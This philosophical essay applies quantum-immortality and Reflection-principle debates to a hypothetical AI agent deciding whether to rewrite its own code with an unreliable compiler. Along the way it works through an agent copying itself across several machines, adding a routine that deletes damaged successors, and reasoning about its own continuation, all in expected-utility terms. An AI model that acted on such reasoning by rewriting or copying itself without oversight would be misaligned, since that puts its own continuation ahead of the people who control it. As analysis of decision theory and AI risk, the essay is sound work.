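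David Lewis had believed something like this since about 1960, when he read a story about a company that claimed to sell travel by matter transmitter but actually made a duplicate of each customer at the destination and killed the original. In a draft from 1998, he wrote that this wasn't very nefarious if the killing was painless, because the customer should anticipate only the experiences of the one who arrives. "One surviving branch is good enough. Who needs two?" he wrote to Peter Lewis in April 2001.

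The fact that nobody experiences being dead doesn't imply that you should be certain of experiencing something else. The blog post *Expecting Immortality* (2007) suggests that we can have negative expectations, meaning that you can expect to have no further experiences without expecting an experience of having none. Suppose you split in two like an amoeba, and someone shoots one of the resulting people a moment later. Part of your expectation should go to seeing the bullet approach and then having no further experiences.

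David Wallace, a philosopher who defends the many-worlds interpretation, objects that the same reasoning would apply in a single world, where nobody experiences being dead either, yet people should certainly expect to die. O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, replies that the cases differ because only branching guarantees that some of the person's experience continues. On this view, a death on one branch is a failure to divide, and the stream of experience never ends. This reply seems fair, but it means that David Lewis's remark about the experience of being dead gives his argument little support. He also needs the claim that having a successor on some branch is enough for a person to expect to survive.

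David Lewis found his own conclusion terrible. If you set aside the branches on which you die, you are still left with those on which you are hurt but survive, so he thought you should mostly expect "cumulative deterioration that stops just short of death" (quoted in *Many worlds*, 2011).

For the same reason, an agent that rescales will not accept every rewrite. Suppose compiler B's weight of 0.2 for survival divides into 0.05 for an intact successor, worth 100, and 0.15 for a damaged one that the agent still counts as its continuation but values at only 10. The rescaled probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75, which gives

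EU(rewrite) = (0.25 × 100) + (0.75 × 10) = 32.5

and the agent keeps its old code, worth 60. But now suppose it can add a routine that deletes any damaged successor before it starts running. The only successors left are intact ones, the rescaled expected utility rises to 100, and the agent goes ahead. With the original weights, the deletion routine makes a bad gamble slightly worse, lowering its expected utility from 6.5 to 5.

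The agent could get the same result without deleting anything by deciding that a damaged program doesn't count as its continuation. *Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty* (Lenart, 2019) makes a similar argument about people. It uses an account of identity that excludes miserable, endless lives from most people's futures, and concludes that we almost certainly have nothing to worry about. This may comfort people who fear David Lewis's conclusion, but it is alarming for an agent choosing whether to rewrite itself, because a stricter view of what counts as survival makes a dangerous rewrite look better.

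### Papineau's objection

Papineau calls Peter Lewis's step "premature renormalization". Both think that subjective probabilities should ideally match objective ones. Papineau's figure of 50% is the objective probability of survival relative to the person's branch at the time of the decision. A successor who emerges from the box should be certain of having survived, because survival has a probability of 100% relative to the successor's narrower branch. Papineau sees no reason to infer that the person should have had the same certainty before getting in.

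Everettians who treat weights as probabilities calculate the probability of a later branch by dividing its weight by the weight of the earlier branch it split from. If the agent's present branch has a weight of 1, success with compiler B has a probability of 0.2/1 = 0.2. After the rewrite, the successor's branch has a weight of 0.2, so success has a probability of 0.2/0.2 = 1 relative to that branch. An agent that rescales before the rewrite makes the mistake of dividing by the weight of a branch it hasn't reached.

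The answer would still be 0.2 if a quantum event had also assigned the compiler, because the agent would still divide by the weight of its present branch, on which it already has compiler B.

Franklin (2023), in *A Challenge for Humean Everettians*, discusses a different problem but supports Papineau's choice of probability. Franklin distinguishes the range of futures open to an agent at a given time from the sequence of outcomes along any one branch. In a single world we learn about the range from the sequence, but if the many-worlds interpretation is true, some branches contain very misleading sequences, such as the unbroken run of successes seen by an agent that has survived ten rewrites with compiler B. Franklin thinks agents should use the range of futures open to them when they decide, and that even someone with a misleading history would do best to bet according to the ordinary weights.

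Peter Lewis could reply that he never inferred the agent's credence from its successor's. He rescaled because the agent has no successor on the other branch. Papineau's objection doesn't refute that, but Peter Lewis would still need to explain why an outcome should lose its probability because nobody is there to see it. Papineau considers and rejects the suggestion that only experiences have value. That suggestion is about the utility of failure anyway, and would leave its probability at 0.8.

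### Branches without minds

You would have good reason to ignore the fatal branch if it didn't exist. Some people adopted a "many minds" view because they thought reality doesn't divide into branches by itself. The wave function can be split mathematically in many ways, most of which correspond to nothing we would recognise, and on this view a branch becomes definite only because a mind experiences it. Papineau accepts that, if branches depend on minds in this way, there may be no future branch on which you die, and hence no reason to stay out of the box.

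He doubts that this was Peter Lewis's reason, since Peter Lewis says his argument also applies to versions of the theory in which physical processes produce the branches. Other supporters of many minds chose the name for unrelated reasons. One was to make clear that a measurement affects only the things that interact with it and doesn't split the whole universe.

Even the mind-dependent view would seldom help a self-modifying agent. Papineau points out that other people's experiences could make a branch definite, so an operator watching a dead machine would be enough to make the branch without a successor real. On this view, an action would carry no danger only if it left no minds at all. Papineau is not reassured by a theory that implies the box is dangerous but probably destroying all sentient life is not.

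### Whether branch weights are objective probabilities

Papineau (2004), in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, answers David Lewis along the same lines. Everettians already have a rule for expecting future branches in proportion to their weights, which David Lewis called "intensities". David Lewis restricts the rule to futures containing a living successor, and Papineau sees no reason for the change. Before a fifty-fifty experiment, you can expect the branch on which you die to the same degree as the one on which you live.

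O'Brien objects that Papineau assumes what he needs to prove. On the many-worlds interpretation, every allowed outcome happens and nothing about the whole is uncertain, so there are no objective probabilities for a credence to match. There are only intensities, and the dispute is about how an agent should turn them into credences.

David Lewis had made a similar complaint, that Everettians can't derive their rule about intensities from the familiar rule that credences should match chances. Papineau replied in 2003 that they don't need to, because the new rule replaces the old one, and that nobody has justified the old one either. This seems a sufficient answer to O'Brien as well. Peter Lewis grants that weights should guide bets made outside the box, so he already accepts a rule that turns them into credences, and it is fair to ask why that rule should change inside the box. But O'Brien is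 right that Papineau can't treat the match with objective probability as separate evidence for his answer, since whether weights are objective probabilities is part of the question.

Wallace has tried to do better by deriving the Born rule from principles of rational choice, building on the physicist David Deutsch's work. In *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012), he argues that someone who prefers certain life to certain death must also prefer life on high-weight branches and death on low-weight ones to the reverse. He concedes that this does not conclusively refute quantum immortality. O'Brien explains that it falls short because such derivations show how to weigh the outcomes an agent cares about, but a defender of quantum immortality denies that branches without a successor are among those outcomes, at least where only the agent's own experience is at stake.

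Applying Wallace's requirement to the compilers still shows how strange rescaling is. An agent that rescales wouldn't give up anything to exchange B for A. If the weight of success were exactly zero, the agent would have to divide zero by zero, so it would need a separate rule for certain destruction. Under that rule it would presumably keep the old code, so an arbitrarily small increase in the weight would move it from refusing a rewrite to being sure that the rewrite will work.

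Some critics deny that weights can guide any choice. In *Against Many Worlds*, Adlam and Barandes (2026) review the possible ways for Everettians to obtain the Born rule and argue that none can succeed, for structural reasons. If they are right, Papineau can't justify his figure of 0.2 for a world with branches. This wouldn't help an agent that wanted to use 1 instead, because it too needs weights to compare damaged successors with intact ones. An interpretation that can't account for the probabilities seen in experiments also gives little reason to believe in the other branches.

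### Which successor is the agent

In 2004, Paul Tappenden defended Peter Lewis's argument against Papineau's objections. Ćirković agrees with Tappenden and thinks that he and Lewis together vindicate quantum suicide on most versions of the many-worlds interpretation. He calls Papineau's approach rather ad hoc because he thinks it relies on assigning a negative value to the branch on which Hugh is dead. But Ćirković overlooks Papineau's main objection, which concerns the probability of the fatal branch and would hold whatever value Hugh assigned to that branch.

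Ćirković shows that the chance of "Hugh will survive" depends on what happens to Hugh when the branches divide. If Hugh continues on both branches, the chance is 1, because he is certain to survive on at least one. If he continues on neither, because new individuals replace him on both, the chance is 0. If he continues only on the branch where the gun clicks, the chance is 0.5. In each case Hugh's credence should match the chance, so Ćirković concludes that quantum suicide never violates the Principal Principle. For the agent with compiler B, the three chances are 1, 0 and 0.2.

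The probability that at least one branch will contain a successor is 1, but so is the probability that at least one branch will contain no successor. An agent can't use both figures in an expected utility calculation, because they sum to 2. With the original utilities, it would compute 100 + 0 = 100 for rewriting and 60 for keeping the old code, so it would rewrite. Subtracting 50 from all three utilities should make no difference, but rewriting would then be worth 50 − 50 = 0 and keeping the old code would be worth 10, so the agent would keep the old code. It needs probabilities that sum to 1. It can get them from the weights or by rescaling, and the certainty that a successor will exist somewhere is no reason to prefer either method.

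The figure of 0 is even less useful. If an agent ceases to exist whenever branches divide, it can't preserve itself by keeping its old code, because quantum events around it will keep dividing the branches.

O'Brien connects such answers with three philosophical accounts of personal identity. Derek Parfit held that there are no facts about identity beyond the physical and psychological ones, so every successor with the right psychological continuity has an equal claim. Theodore Sider identified a person with a momentary stage, and it can be true of that stage that it "will be" a successor on each branch, even though the successors are not identical to one another. David Lewis thought of a person as a whole series of stages, so if a person later divides, there were two people all along. As Tappenden describes this view, the present stage belongs to many people, one for each future branch.

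On David Lewis's account, the agent can ask which of those individuals it is. If it has compiler B, it can give the answer "one that survives" a credence of 0.2, as it might with any fact it doesn't know. O'Brien thinks that Papineau's probability needs something like this to count as ordinary uncertainty. He considers this a serious drawback for Everettians such as Wallace and the physicist Sean Carroll, who want to add as little as possible to the wave function, because a hidden fact about which future person you are is a large addition.

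Surprisingly, David Lewis, who invented the account, drew the opposite conclusion and didn't think it made death something to expect. In his letter to Peter Lewis, he supported the remark about one surviving branch by citing pages 73 to 76 of a 1983 volume of his papers. Those pages are in "Survival and Identity", the essay to which O'Brien traces the account.

Franklin points out that if two people are exactly alike physically at a time, they have the same beliefs at that time. The individuals who share the agent's present stage must therefore share one credence, which is especially clear because the agent is a program in a single state. A credence of 1 would suit those that survive but mislead the rest. The weight of 0.2 is the obvious compromise, although this argument doesn't prove that it is the right one.

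Saunders and Wallace (2008), answering Tappenden's criticisms in *Saunders and Wallace reply*, look for a way of talking about persons that still works when people branch, and don't claim to uncover deep truths about identity. An agent that chose its account of identity because it works as a way of talking could hardly rely on it when deciding whether to destroy its only copy.

### A delay before the end

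O'Brien restricts his defence of quantum immortality to cases in which death comes at the instant of branching. If there is a delay, the person exists for a while on both branches and can wonder which one they are on. Carroll and others have used this kind of uncertainty to argue for the ordinary probabilities. For example, someone who may already have received a fatal dose of radiation has no obvious justification for being certain that they haven't. As a case without a delay, O'Brien gives vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a bubble of more stable space expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches before anyone can see it coming.

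A program could meet the condition more easily. If the agent halts before the quantum device gives its reading, and only a successor ever starts up again, no running agent is ever on a doomed branch. If the old code keeps running while the system takes the reading and begins to overwrite that code, a running agent is on a doomed branch for a moment. It would be odd if an agent should have a credence of 1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, when the cases differ only in the millisecond at which the program stops.

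Rescaling also gives different answers depending on whether we count a process as one event or two. Suppose the agent commits to the rewrite before a quantum event assigns it a compiler. The final weights are 0.4 for a successor built by compiler A, 0.1 for a successor built by compiler B, and 0.5 for no successor. If the agent treats the assignment and the rewrite as one event and rescales once, it gets 0.8 and 0.2 for the two kinds of successor. If it treats them as two events, it has nothing to rescale after the assignment, because a living agent exists on both kinds of branch, and each compiler keeps its probability of 0.5. Rescaling for the rewrite within each branch then gives 0.5 for each kind of successor.

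The difference can change a decision. If a successor built by compiler B were worth only 10, the agent would value its commitment at

(0.8 × 100) + (0.2 × 10) = 82

by the first method and at

(0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 10) = 55

by the second. Only the first figure beats the 60 it would get from keeping its old code. A defender of rescaling could insist on taking each event separately, but would then have to say how short a pause makes two events out of one. The unscaled weights give 41 either way.

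### What will happen, and where the agent will find itself

O'Brien thinks much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. Someone about to undergo quantum suicide can ask what they should expect to happen, and O'Brien agrees that the Born rule answers this, even when what happens is their own death. They can also ask in which futures they should expect to find themselves. He reads this as a conditional question about what a successor should expect to experience, given that the person will have successors somewhere. Branches without a successor are irrelevant to this second question, so the answer is survival with probability 1, and the Born rule needs no amendment.

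In *Addendum to How to Combine Chance and Determinism*, Jenann Ismael gives the second question a different sense. She takes the Born probability of a result to be the probability of observing that result "here", where "here" refers to a place on one of the branches after the measurement. Before an ordinary measurement, the answers to "where shall I find myself?" then have the usual probabilities. After a failed rewrite nobody is left to say "here", so whether the failed branch counts depends on whether "here" can refer to a place with no speaker, which O'Brien denies.

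He argues that ignoring some branches isn't odd by comparing it to asking what home you could give a child if you had one, a question to which where you would live without a child is irrelevant. The comparison is apt, but a couple who choose the colour of a nursery by supposing that a fertility treatment will work can't use the same supposition to decide whether to pay for the treatment. An agent deciding whether to give up its old code is like the couple deciding whether to pay.

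Carroll resists quantum immortality for reasons closer to common sense. In O'Brien's account of his book *Something Deeply Hidden* (2019), he says that no future self is "really you", and that after branching your successors are different people. Losing a dollar on this branch isn't a good deal just because someone on another branch has won a million. The survival of one successor also doesn't make up for the death of another, so people who dislike the prospect of dying suddenly should dislike it here too. An extract in Literary Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes, How Would You Act* concludes more generally that branching matters much less to how we should act than one might guess.

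O'Brien doesn't claim to refute Carroll. He thinks there may be no fact about which of the two questions an agent should care about, and that the choice may come down to values. To make his own preference attractive, he tells a story about a society that depends on fusion reactors. After twenty years, physicists discover that the reactors should have been causing vacuum decay all along, so often that everyone should expect to die within five minutes. The survivors are terrified at first. But nothing ever seems to happen, closing the reactors would cause famine and war, and in time most people come to expect that they will personally go on living.

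The story is psychologically believable, but it is a weak argument because it relies only on the survivors' opinions. O'Brien acknowledges that almost all of the original population's successors are dead and have no opinion. A comment in the discussion *Quantum immortality sounds exactly like the mythical hell* makes a similar point without any physics, using the example of a pill that gives you violent diarrhoea and also makes you believe that taking it was a good idea. Everyone who has taken the pill recommends it, but their recommendations give you no reason to take it.

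### The rewrite in many worlds and in one

Suppose the many-worlds interpretation is true and the outcome of the rewrite depends on a quantum device. The positions then give the agent these credences in survival.

| Basis for the credence | Compiler A | Compiler B | Choice with compiler B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights rescaled over the branches with a successor | 1 | 1 | Rewrite |
| Weights relative to the agent's branch when it decides | 0.8 | 0.2 | Keep |
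| The agent continues on every branch | 1 | 1 | Rewrite |
| The agent continues on no branch | 0 | 0 | Survives neither way |
| The agent continues only where the rewrite works | 0.8 | 0.2 | Keep |
| "What will happen?" | 0.8 | 0.2 | Keep |
| "Where shall I find myself?", asked only of successors | 1 | 1 | Rewrite |

Both Lewises would have to accept the first row if they believed in the branches. Papineau accepts the second row, and Wallace and Carroll would agree with him about the choice.

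The quantum device matters less than it may seem. If the new code contains a fatal bug, the rewrite fails on nearly all of the weight, but on some branches of minute weight a hardware fault repairs the bug. *Expecting Immortality* similarly notes that there is always a branch on which a bullet passes straight through you. An agent that rescaled would therefore be certain of surviving a rewrite it knew to be broken. Its only remaining worry would be that most of the surviving weight probably belonged to damaged successors.

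An agent needn't be convinced of all this for it to be dangerous. Let q be its credence that the many-worlds interpretation is true *and* that rescaling is correct, and suppose that it otherwise uses the ordinary chance. With compiler B, its credence in survival is

q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.8q

which passes the threshold of 0.6 when q is above 0.5. If the agent doesn't know its compiler, its credence is 0.5 + 0.5q, and it goes ahead when q is above 0.2. Many people who give the interpretation a fair chance of being true would reject the second half of the conjunction, but an agent that ran the two together could easily exceed 0.2.

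In a single world with ordinary chance, the argument fails at an earlier step because an agent with compiler B, unlike Peter Lewis's person in the box, is not certain to have a successor. The only remaining support for the argument is that nobody will be around to learn of a failure. That is also true of every sudden and fatal accident, and nobody thinks it makes such accidents impossible. On each of the positions above, an agent in a single world that knows it has compiler B should have a credence of 0.2 in surviving the rewrite.

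Programs do have a way of branching in a single world, which is to copy themselves, as the company in David Lewis's story copied its customers. Suppose the agent copies itself to several machines and rewrites every copy with compiler B, and the outcomes are independent. With five copies, the chance that at least one rewrite works is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

which is above the threshold, so rewriting all five would be worthwhile for an agent that valued one successor as much as several. With four copies the chance is only 0.59, and it should keep its old code. David Lewis's remark that one surviving branch is good enough would be a reasonable statement of this agent's preferences. The agent still has to calculate the chance that there will be one, and it does so without rescaling anything.

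## When a present credence should follow a future one

Papineau saw no reason to have a survivor's certainty before the box closes, but a general principle about belief seems to give one. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed *Reflection*, the rule that a rational agent should treat its future self as an expert. An agent about to rewrite itself knows that any successor will be certain that the rewrite worked. If the successor is an expert on whether it worked, the agent should apparently already be certain that it will.

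The argument from Reflection is probably the strongest general argument for letting the successor's credence guide the agent. It doesn't depend on branching worlds or a theory of personal identity, and Reflection is plainly good advice in ordinary cases.

### Treating a future self as an expert

Let C₀ be the agent's present credence function and C₁ its credence function at some later time. For any proposition X and number r, Reflection is the rule that

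C₀(X | C₁(X) = r) = r

*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) includes the condition that the agent gives positive credence to C₁(X) being r.

If a doctor is sure that tomorrow's scan will leave her 90% confident of a fracture, it would be strange for her to be only 50% confident today. If she doesn't know what the scan will show, she should average the credences it might leave her with, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is. This gives the more familiar form of the principle:

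C₀(X) = expected value of C₁(X)

Spohn (2023) traces the idea to earlier work, including his own from 1978 and Michael Goldstein's from 1983. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* he accepts it only under restrictions.

Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent's credences make acceptable but that together guarantee it a loss. Briggs sets out the bets in *Distorted Reflection* (2009). Let d be the agent's credence that C₁(X) will be r, and n its credence in X given that C₁(X) will be r. A bookmaker makes two bets with the agent now, and a third later if C₁(X) turns out to be r. Whatever happens, the bets transfer d(r − n) from one side to the other. Unless n equals r, the bookmaker can guarantee a profit by choosing the winning side.

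### The conditions under which it holds

A more informative argument for Reflection starts from the way an agent learns. Suppose that by the later time the agent will have learned exactly one of the propositions E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ and conditioned on it. If it learns Eᵢ, its new credence in X will be C₀(X | Eᵢ). Its expected new credence is therefore

C₀(E₁)C₀(X | E₁) + … + C₀(Eₙ)C₀(X | Eₙ)
= C₀(X & E₁) + … + C₀(X & Eₙ)
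= C₀(X)

This is the law of total expectation, applied to credences. Pruss (2015), in *Van Fraassen's reflection principle*, similarly observes that the credences of an agent that keeps conditioning form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. A gambler's wealth in a series of fair bets is another example.

The agent must be certain now that all of the derivation's assumptions will hold. It must update by conditioning, and only on true evidence. It must also lose no evidence, because each new credence starts from everything in C₀. Finally, the Eᵢ must cover every possible case, or the sum in the second line may come to less than C₀(X). This last condition, which we can call *coverage*, requires that whatever happens, there is a later agent that has learned something and has a credence in X.

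Coverage is easy to overlook, because it holds for any agent that will still exist. Pruss, for example, requires only that you be certain you will remain rational. But an agent must exist to be rational, so one that meets Pruss's condition is already certain it will survive and can't use the principle to become certain of that.

### When nobody holds the other credence

The agent that doesn't know whether it has compiler A or compiler B has credence 0.5 in each, and a rewrite would work with probability 0.5. The probability that it has compiler A and the rewrite works is 0.4, so success is evidence for compiler A, and the successor's credence in compiler A should be 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the rewrite fails, the correct credence in compiler A is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, but there will be an agent to hold that credence only if the original can be restored from a backup.

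| | Probability | Credence in compiler A | Credence that the rewrite worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite works | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Rewrite fails, and a backup runs | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average over both cases | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average over successors only | | 0.8 | 1 |

The agent with a backup can obey Reflection, since the averages over both cases match its present credences. The agent without a backup can average only over its successors. If it adopted that average, it would raise its credence in compiler A from 0.5 to 0.8 without learning anything about its compiler, and it would become certain that the rewrite would work.

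We can say exactly how large the mistake is. Let S be survival and p its probability. Provided that the successors reason well, the average of their credences in X is C₀(X | S), and it exceeds the correct credence by

C₀(X | S) − C₀(X) = (1 − p) × [C₀(X | S) − C₀(X | not S)]

The error about compiler A is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3, and the error about survival is 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. If the agent knows that it has compiler B, the error about survival is 0.8.

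The original form of Reflection still holds if "C₁(S) = 1" is read as "there will be a successor, and its credence in survival will be 1". On that supposition, the agent's credence in survival should be 1. Similarly, given that there will be a successor with a credence of 0.8 in compiler A, the agent's credence in compiler A should be 0.8. But the step from this conditional rule to the expected value fails, because the conditions no longer cover all the cases.

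So van Fraassen's Dutch book gives the agent no reason to become certain. In Briggs's formula, n and r are both 1, and the guaranteed transfer is d(1 − 1) = 0. A bookmaker could buy a ticket that pays £1 if the agent survives from an agent with compiler B for 20p, and sell it back to the successor for £1. But if the rewrite failed, there would be no successor to buy the ticket, and the bookmaker would lose the 20p.

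Van Fraassen's later *General Reflection Principle* does cause a problem. As quoted in *Sleeping Beauty and the Forgetful Bayesian*, it requires a present opinion about an event to lie in the range spanned by the opinions one may later have about it. The only credence the agent may later have in survival is 1, so its present credence would also have to be 1. The same paper observes that an ideal Bayesian agent, whose precise credences change only by conditioning on evidence, satisfies the principle automatically. The agent in the example fits that description while it exists, but it violates the principle because in some cases it stops having credences at all.

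A result in *Superconditioning* (2024) partly explains why more detail about the successor would not help. The paper deals with agents whose credences shift although they can't state what they have learned. One can represent such a shift as conditioning in a finer-grained probability space exactly when a generalised form of Reflection holds. In the running example, the only later credence in compiler A is 0.8, so no weighted average of later credences equals the present 0.5. Reaching 0.5 would take a lower credence, such as 0.2, which has to come from something other than a successor.

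### A later time that may never come

Perhaps the agent has chosen an awkward later time. "When my successor first runs" specifies the time by an event rather than a date, and Reflection needs care when the later time is uncertain.

Frank Arntzenius argued in 2003 that Reflection can fail even for someone who reasons perfectly. In a case he credited to John Collins, a prisoner has two clocks that run at the right speed, but one is an hour ahead of the other and the prisoner has no idea which is right. The jailer has tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, the light in the cell will go out at midnight, and if it landed tails, the light will stay on all night. Early in the evening the prisoner's credence in heads is 1/2.

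At 11:30 the light will certainly be on. If the slower clock is right, the clocks will then read 11:30 and 12:30, so for all the prisoner knows midnight has passed and the light has stayed on. This is evidence for tails, and it lowers the credence in heads to 1/3. If the faster clock is right, they will read 10:30 and 11:30, midnight cannot have passed, and the credence will still be 1/2. The prisoner's expected credence in heads at 11:30 is therefore

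(1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 5/12

The prisoner can work this out in advance, but obviously has no reason to think that the coin favours tails.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004), in *Stopping to Reflect*, reply that neither conditioning nor Reflection is mandatory for a rational agent. They analyse such cases using the theory of random processes, in which a *stopping time* is a time that an observer can always recognise when it arrives, from the information available then. The moment a gambler doubles his money is a stopping time, but the moment he is as far ahead as he will ever be is not, because he would need to know the future to recognise it.

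Schervish and colleagues prove that Reflection holds for an agent that never loses information and conditions on what it learns, when the later time is either a fixed time the agent can recognise or a stopping time that is sure to arrive. They also consider a later time that is not a stopping time, so that when it comes, the agent's credence that it has come is above 0 but below 1. Reflection then fails. For example, when the prisoner's clocks read 11:30 and 12:30 and the light is on, the prisoner's credence that it is 11:30 is only 2/3.

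If we replace 11:30 with a time that the prisoner can recognise, such as when the slower clock reads 11:30, Reflection works again. There is a probability of 3/4 that the light will be on then, which gives a credence of 1/3 in heads, and a probability of 1/4 that it will be off, which gives a credence of 1:

(3/4 × 1/3) + (1/4 × 1) = 1/2

The earlier average was too low because it included only moments at which the light was on.

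The moment when a successor first runs avoids the prisoner's problem, because the successor can tell that the moment has come and so has credence 1 that it has. If we treat the moment as never arriving when the rewrite fails, it is also a stopping time for an operator who is watching, since the usual definition allows stopping times that never arrive. But the theorem guarantees Reflection only if the time is certain to come, and the rewrite may fail. Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and plays a fair game until reaching £2 or going broke, with an even chance of each. It would be a mistake to infer that the game doubles your money by looking only at gamblers who reach £2. An agent that averages over its successors makes the same mistake, because it leaves out the cases where no successor runs.

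### Experts who are there in either case

Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, points out that if we defer to our future selves because we trust them, we should also defer to anyone else whom we trust more than our present selves. An operator who watches the rewrite and will still be there whether or not the agent survives is a good candidate. If the agent has compiler B, there is a 0.2 probability that the operator will end up with credence 1 in the agent's survival and a 0.8 probability that the operator will end up with credence 0, so the expected credence is 0.2. The successor and the operator would agree completely if the rewrite worked, so the operator is the better expert only because the operator also has a credence when it fails.

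Bovens discusses a complication in deferring to other people, using a card game that the philosopher Anna Mahtani invented. A dealer secretly chooses one of three players as "the mug", who gets a joker, and another as "the lucky player", who gets an ace. A fair coin decides whether the remaining player gets a joker or an ace. Before looking at her card, one player, Alice, has a credence of 1/2 that the dealer has dealt two aces. Anyone who turns over a joker should lower that credence to 1/3, and anyone who turns over an ace should raise it to 2/3. Alice therefore knows that the mug, after looking, will have more information than she has now and a credence of 1/3. She shouldn't adopt the mug's credence, because the same reasoning would also tell her to adopt the lucky player's credence of 2/3.

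Mahtani concludes that you should defer to someone under a description only if they would keep their credence on learning that the description fits them. The mug fails this test, because a player who learned that she was the mug would go back to 1/2. Bovens prefers to have Alice average the credences of her possible future selves. She is equally likely to see a joker or an ace, and the average of 1/3 and 2/3 is 1/2.

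"The survivor" resembles "the mug" in that the outcome determines who fits the description. But the survivor passes Mahtani's test, since it already knows that it is the survivor and its credence stays at 1. Bovens reads a condition into Mahtani's principle that does exclude the survivor. The agent must know that the trusted person is actual, and an agent with compiler B doesn't know that there will be a survivor. (An agent that believes in many worlds does know that there will be one on some branch, and would need Papineau's reply instead.) Bovens's remedy also requires coverage. If every player who turned over a joker died before forming an opinion, Alice's only possible later credence would be 2/3.

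### Successors whose reasoning has changed

In the cases so far the successor has reasoned well, but a rewrite may make it reason worse, because it can alter the code that does the reasoning. Philosophers have discussed many cases in which people expect their own judgement to get worse. David Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take it, you know that you will have this confidence, but that gives you no reason to think that you can fly. Maher's *Diachronic Rationality* (1992) uses the more familiar example of a person who, after ten drinks, will feel sure that they can drive safely.

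In another of Arntzenius's cases, the damage is less obvious. Monks toss a coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the trip with memories of the mountains. Suppose you are now walking through the mountains. You should be certain of your route, but you know that your credence will fall to 1/2 when you arrive, even though nobody will have tampered with your mind, because you would have the same memories either way. A self-modifying agent could easily end up in the same position. Suppose it has read the label "A", but every successor will have "A" in its records whichever compiler built it. The agent's credence in compiler A should be 1, but its successor's should be only 0.8.

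Briggs proposes a *Qualified Reflection* principle that excludes these cases. It applies only when the agent is certain that, whatever evidence it receives, its later credence in X given that evidence will equal its present credence in X given the same evidence, and that anything it comes to accept as evidence will be true. Briggs proves that Reflection follows from these conditions and some idealising assumptions, including that the possible bodies of evidence cover every case without overlapping. Because the evidence must cover every case, Qualified Reflection doesn't support adopting the survivor's certainty either.

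Hardly any agent could be certain that it will always condition correctly. Briggs therefore adds a rule called *Distorted Reflection*, which follows from the probability calculus:

C₀(X | C₁(X) = r) = r − Dᵣ

Here Dᵣ is the amount by which the agent expects r to exceed the credence that the later evidence supports by the agent's present standards, given that its later credence is r. For example, suppose you are 90% sure that a magician knows how a coin landed, but you know that you will believe his report completely even if he is guessing. When he reports heads, there is a 5% probability that he is guessing wrongly, so D₁ is 0.05, and your present credence in heads, given that he will convince you of it, should be 0.95.

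The correction can be much larger for a rewrite. Suppose the agent has compiler B, and some failures produce a running program that the agent would not accept as its continuation. The new code also contains a line that sets the credence in "the original agent has survived" to 1. Any running program could determine whether this statement is true by comparing its goals with the old ones, but the line overrides the result.

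| What the rewrite leaves | Probability | Credence in survival | Credence the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accepted successor | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| A program the agent would reject | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing that runs | 0.3 | None | None |

The total probability that something will be running with a credence of 1 is 0.7, so

D₁ = [0.2 × (1 − 1) + 0.5 × (1 − 0)] / 0.7 = 0.71

and the agent's credence in survival, given that there will be a program that is certain of it, should be 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. This still leaves out the case in which nothing runs. Including it gives 0.7 × 0.29 = 0.2, which is the chance we started with. An agent that took the installed certainty at face value would value the rewrite at 100 and go ahead. Correcting for the distortion reduces the figure to 29, and restoring coverage reduces it to 20.

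Briggs's correction can't replace coverage. In the original example, where a failed rewrite leaves nothing running, the successor's certainty is perfectly accurate, so D₁ is 0 and the corrected credence is still 1.

A change in reasoning can also be an improvement, which is presumably why the agent wants a rewrite. Briggs considers a similar problem, in which an agnostic may enrol at a university where the professors all think that people can choose what to believe, and expects to come out 90% confident that God exists. The agnostic should defer to their future self if the university teaches students to notice evidence they had missed, but not if it ruins their judgement, and may well be unsure which it does. Distorted Reflection allows for this, because the agent can treat the successor's credence as evidence. An agent that thinks its successor will be much better at arithmetic can expect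 little distortion in the successor's sums, even where it would have given a different answer itself. But the agent has to make that judgement with its old code, and Briggs concedes that the account does not cover an education that leads someone to question conditioning itself. It is harder to say whether an AI system could prove its successor trustworthy.

Someone who expects to take LSQ and sensibly ignores its effects will have n well below r, which leaves them open to a Dutch book. A bookmaker who knew about the drug could profit by betting with them before and after they took it. Briggs replies that this reveals self-doubt, not incoherence. People who suspect that their future beliefs will be faulty may be right, and their present beliefs can still be consistent.

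Maher denies that rationality requires Reflection, but argues that under suitable conditions it is irrational to *carry out* a change in one's credences that violates it. This argument applies better to a self-modifying agent than to most people, because the agent decides whether the change will happen. If the agent finds that a rewrite would make it certain of something regardless of the evidence, it should remove the line responsible from the new code, or at least count it against the rewrite, rather than become certain in advance.

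### Rationality one moment at a time

Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires any special fit between an agent's earlier and later credences. Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that, in judging rationality, the relation between one person at two times is not importantly different from the relation between two people. Sarah Moss defended a similar view in 2015, on which what you ought to believe at a moment depends only on your mental states at that moment. Hedden accepts that his view conflicts with Reflection, and also with conditioning understood as a rule about how new credences must fit old ones.

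On this view an agent with compiler B can rationally have a credence of 0.2 in survival and its successor a credence of 1, since each goes by its own evidence. The two credences are compatible, as two people's different credences can be when only one of them has seen the result. Puzzles about personal identity partly motivate Hedden's view, and it has the advantage that the agent can set its credence without first deciding whether the successor would be the same agent. The agent can still defer to its successor as it would to any well-informed stranger. But the successor will exist only if the agent survives the modification, so its credence is a poor guide to whether the agent will survive.

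Christensen answers the Dutch book argument similarly, comparing a conflict between your beliefs at different times to a disagreement between two people. Briggs objects that we could not make inferences or plans unless our earlier and later selves cohered more than two strangers do.

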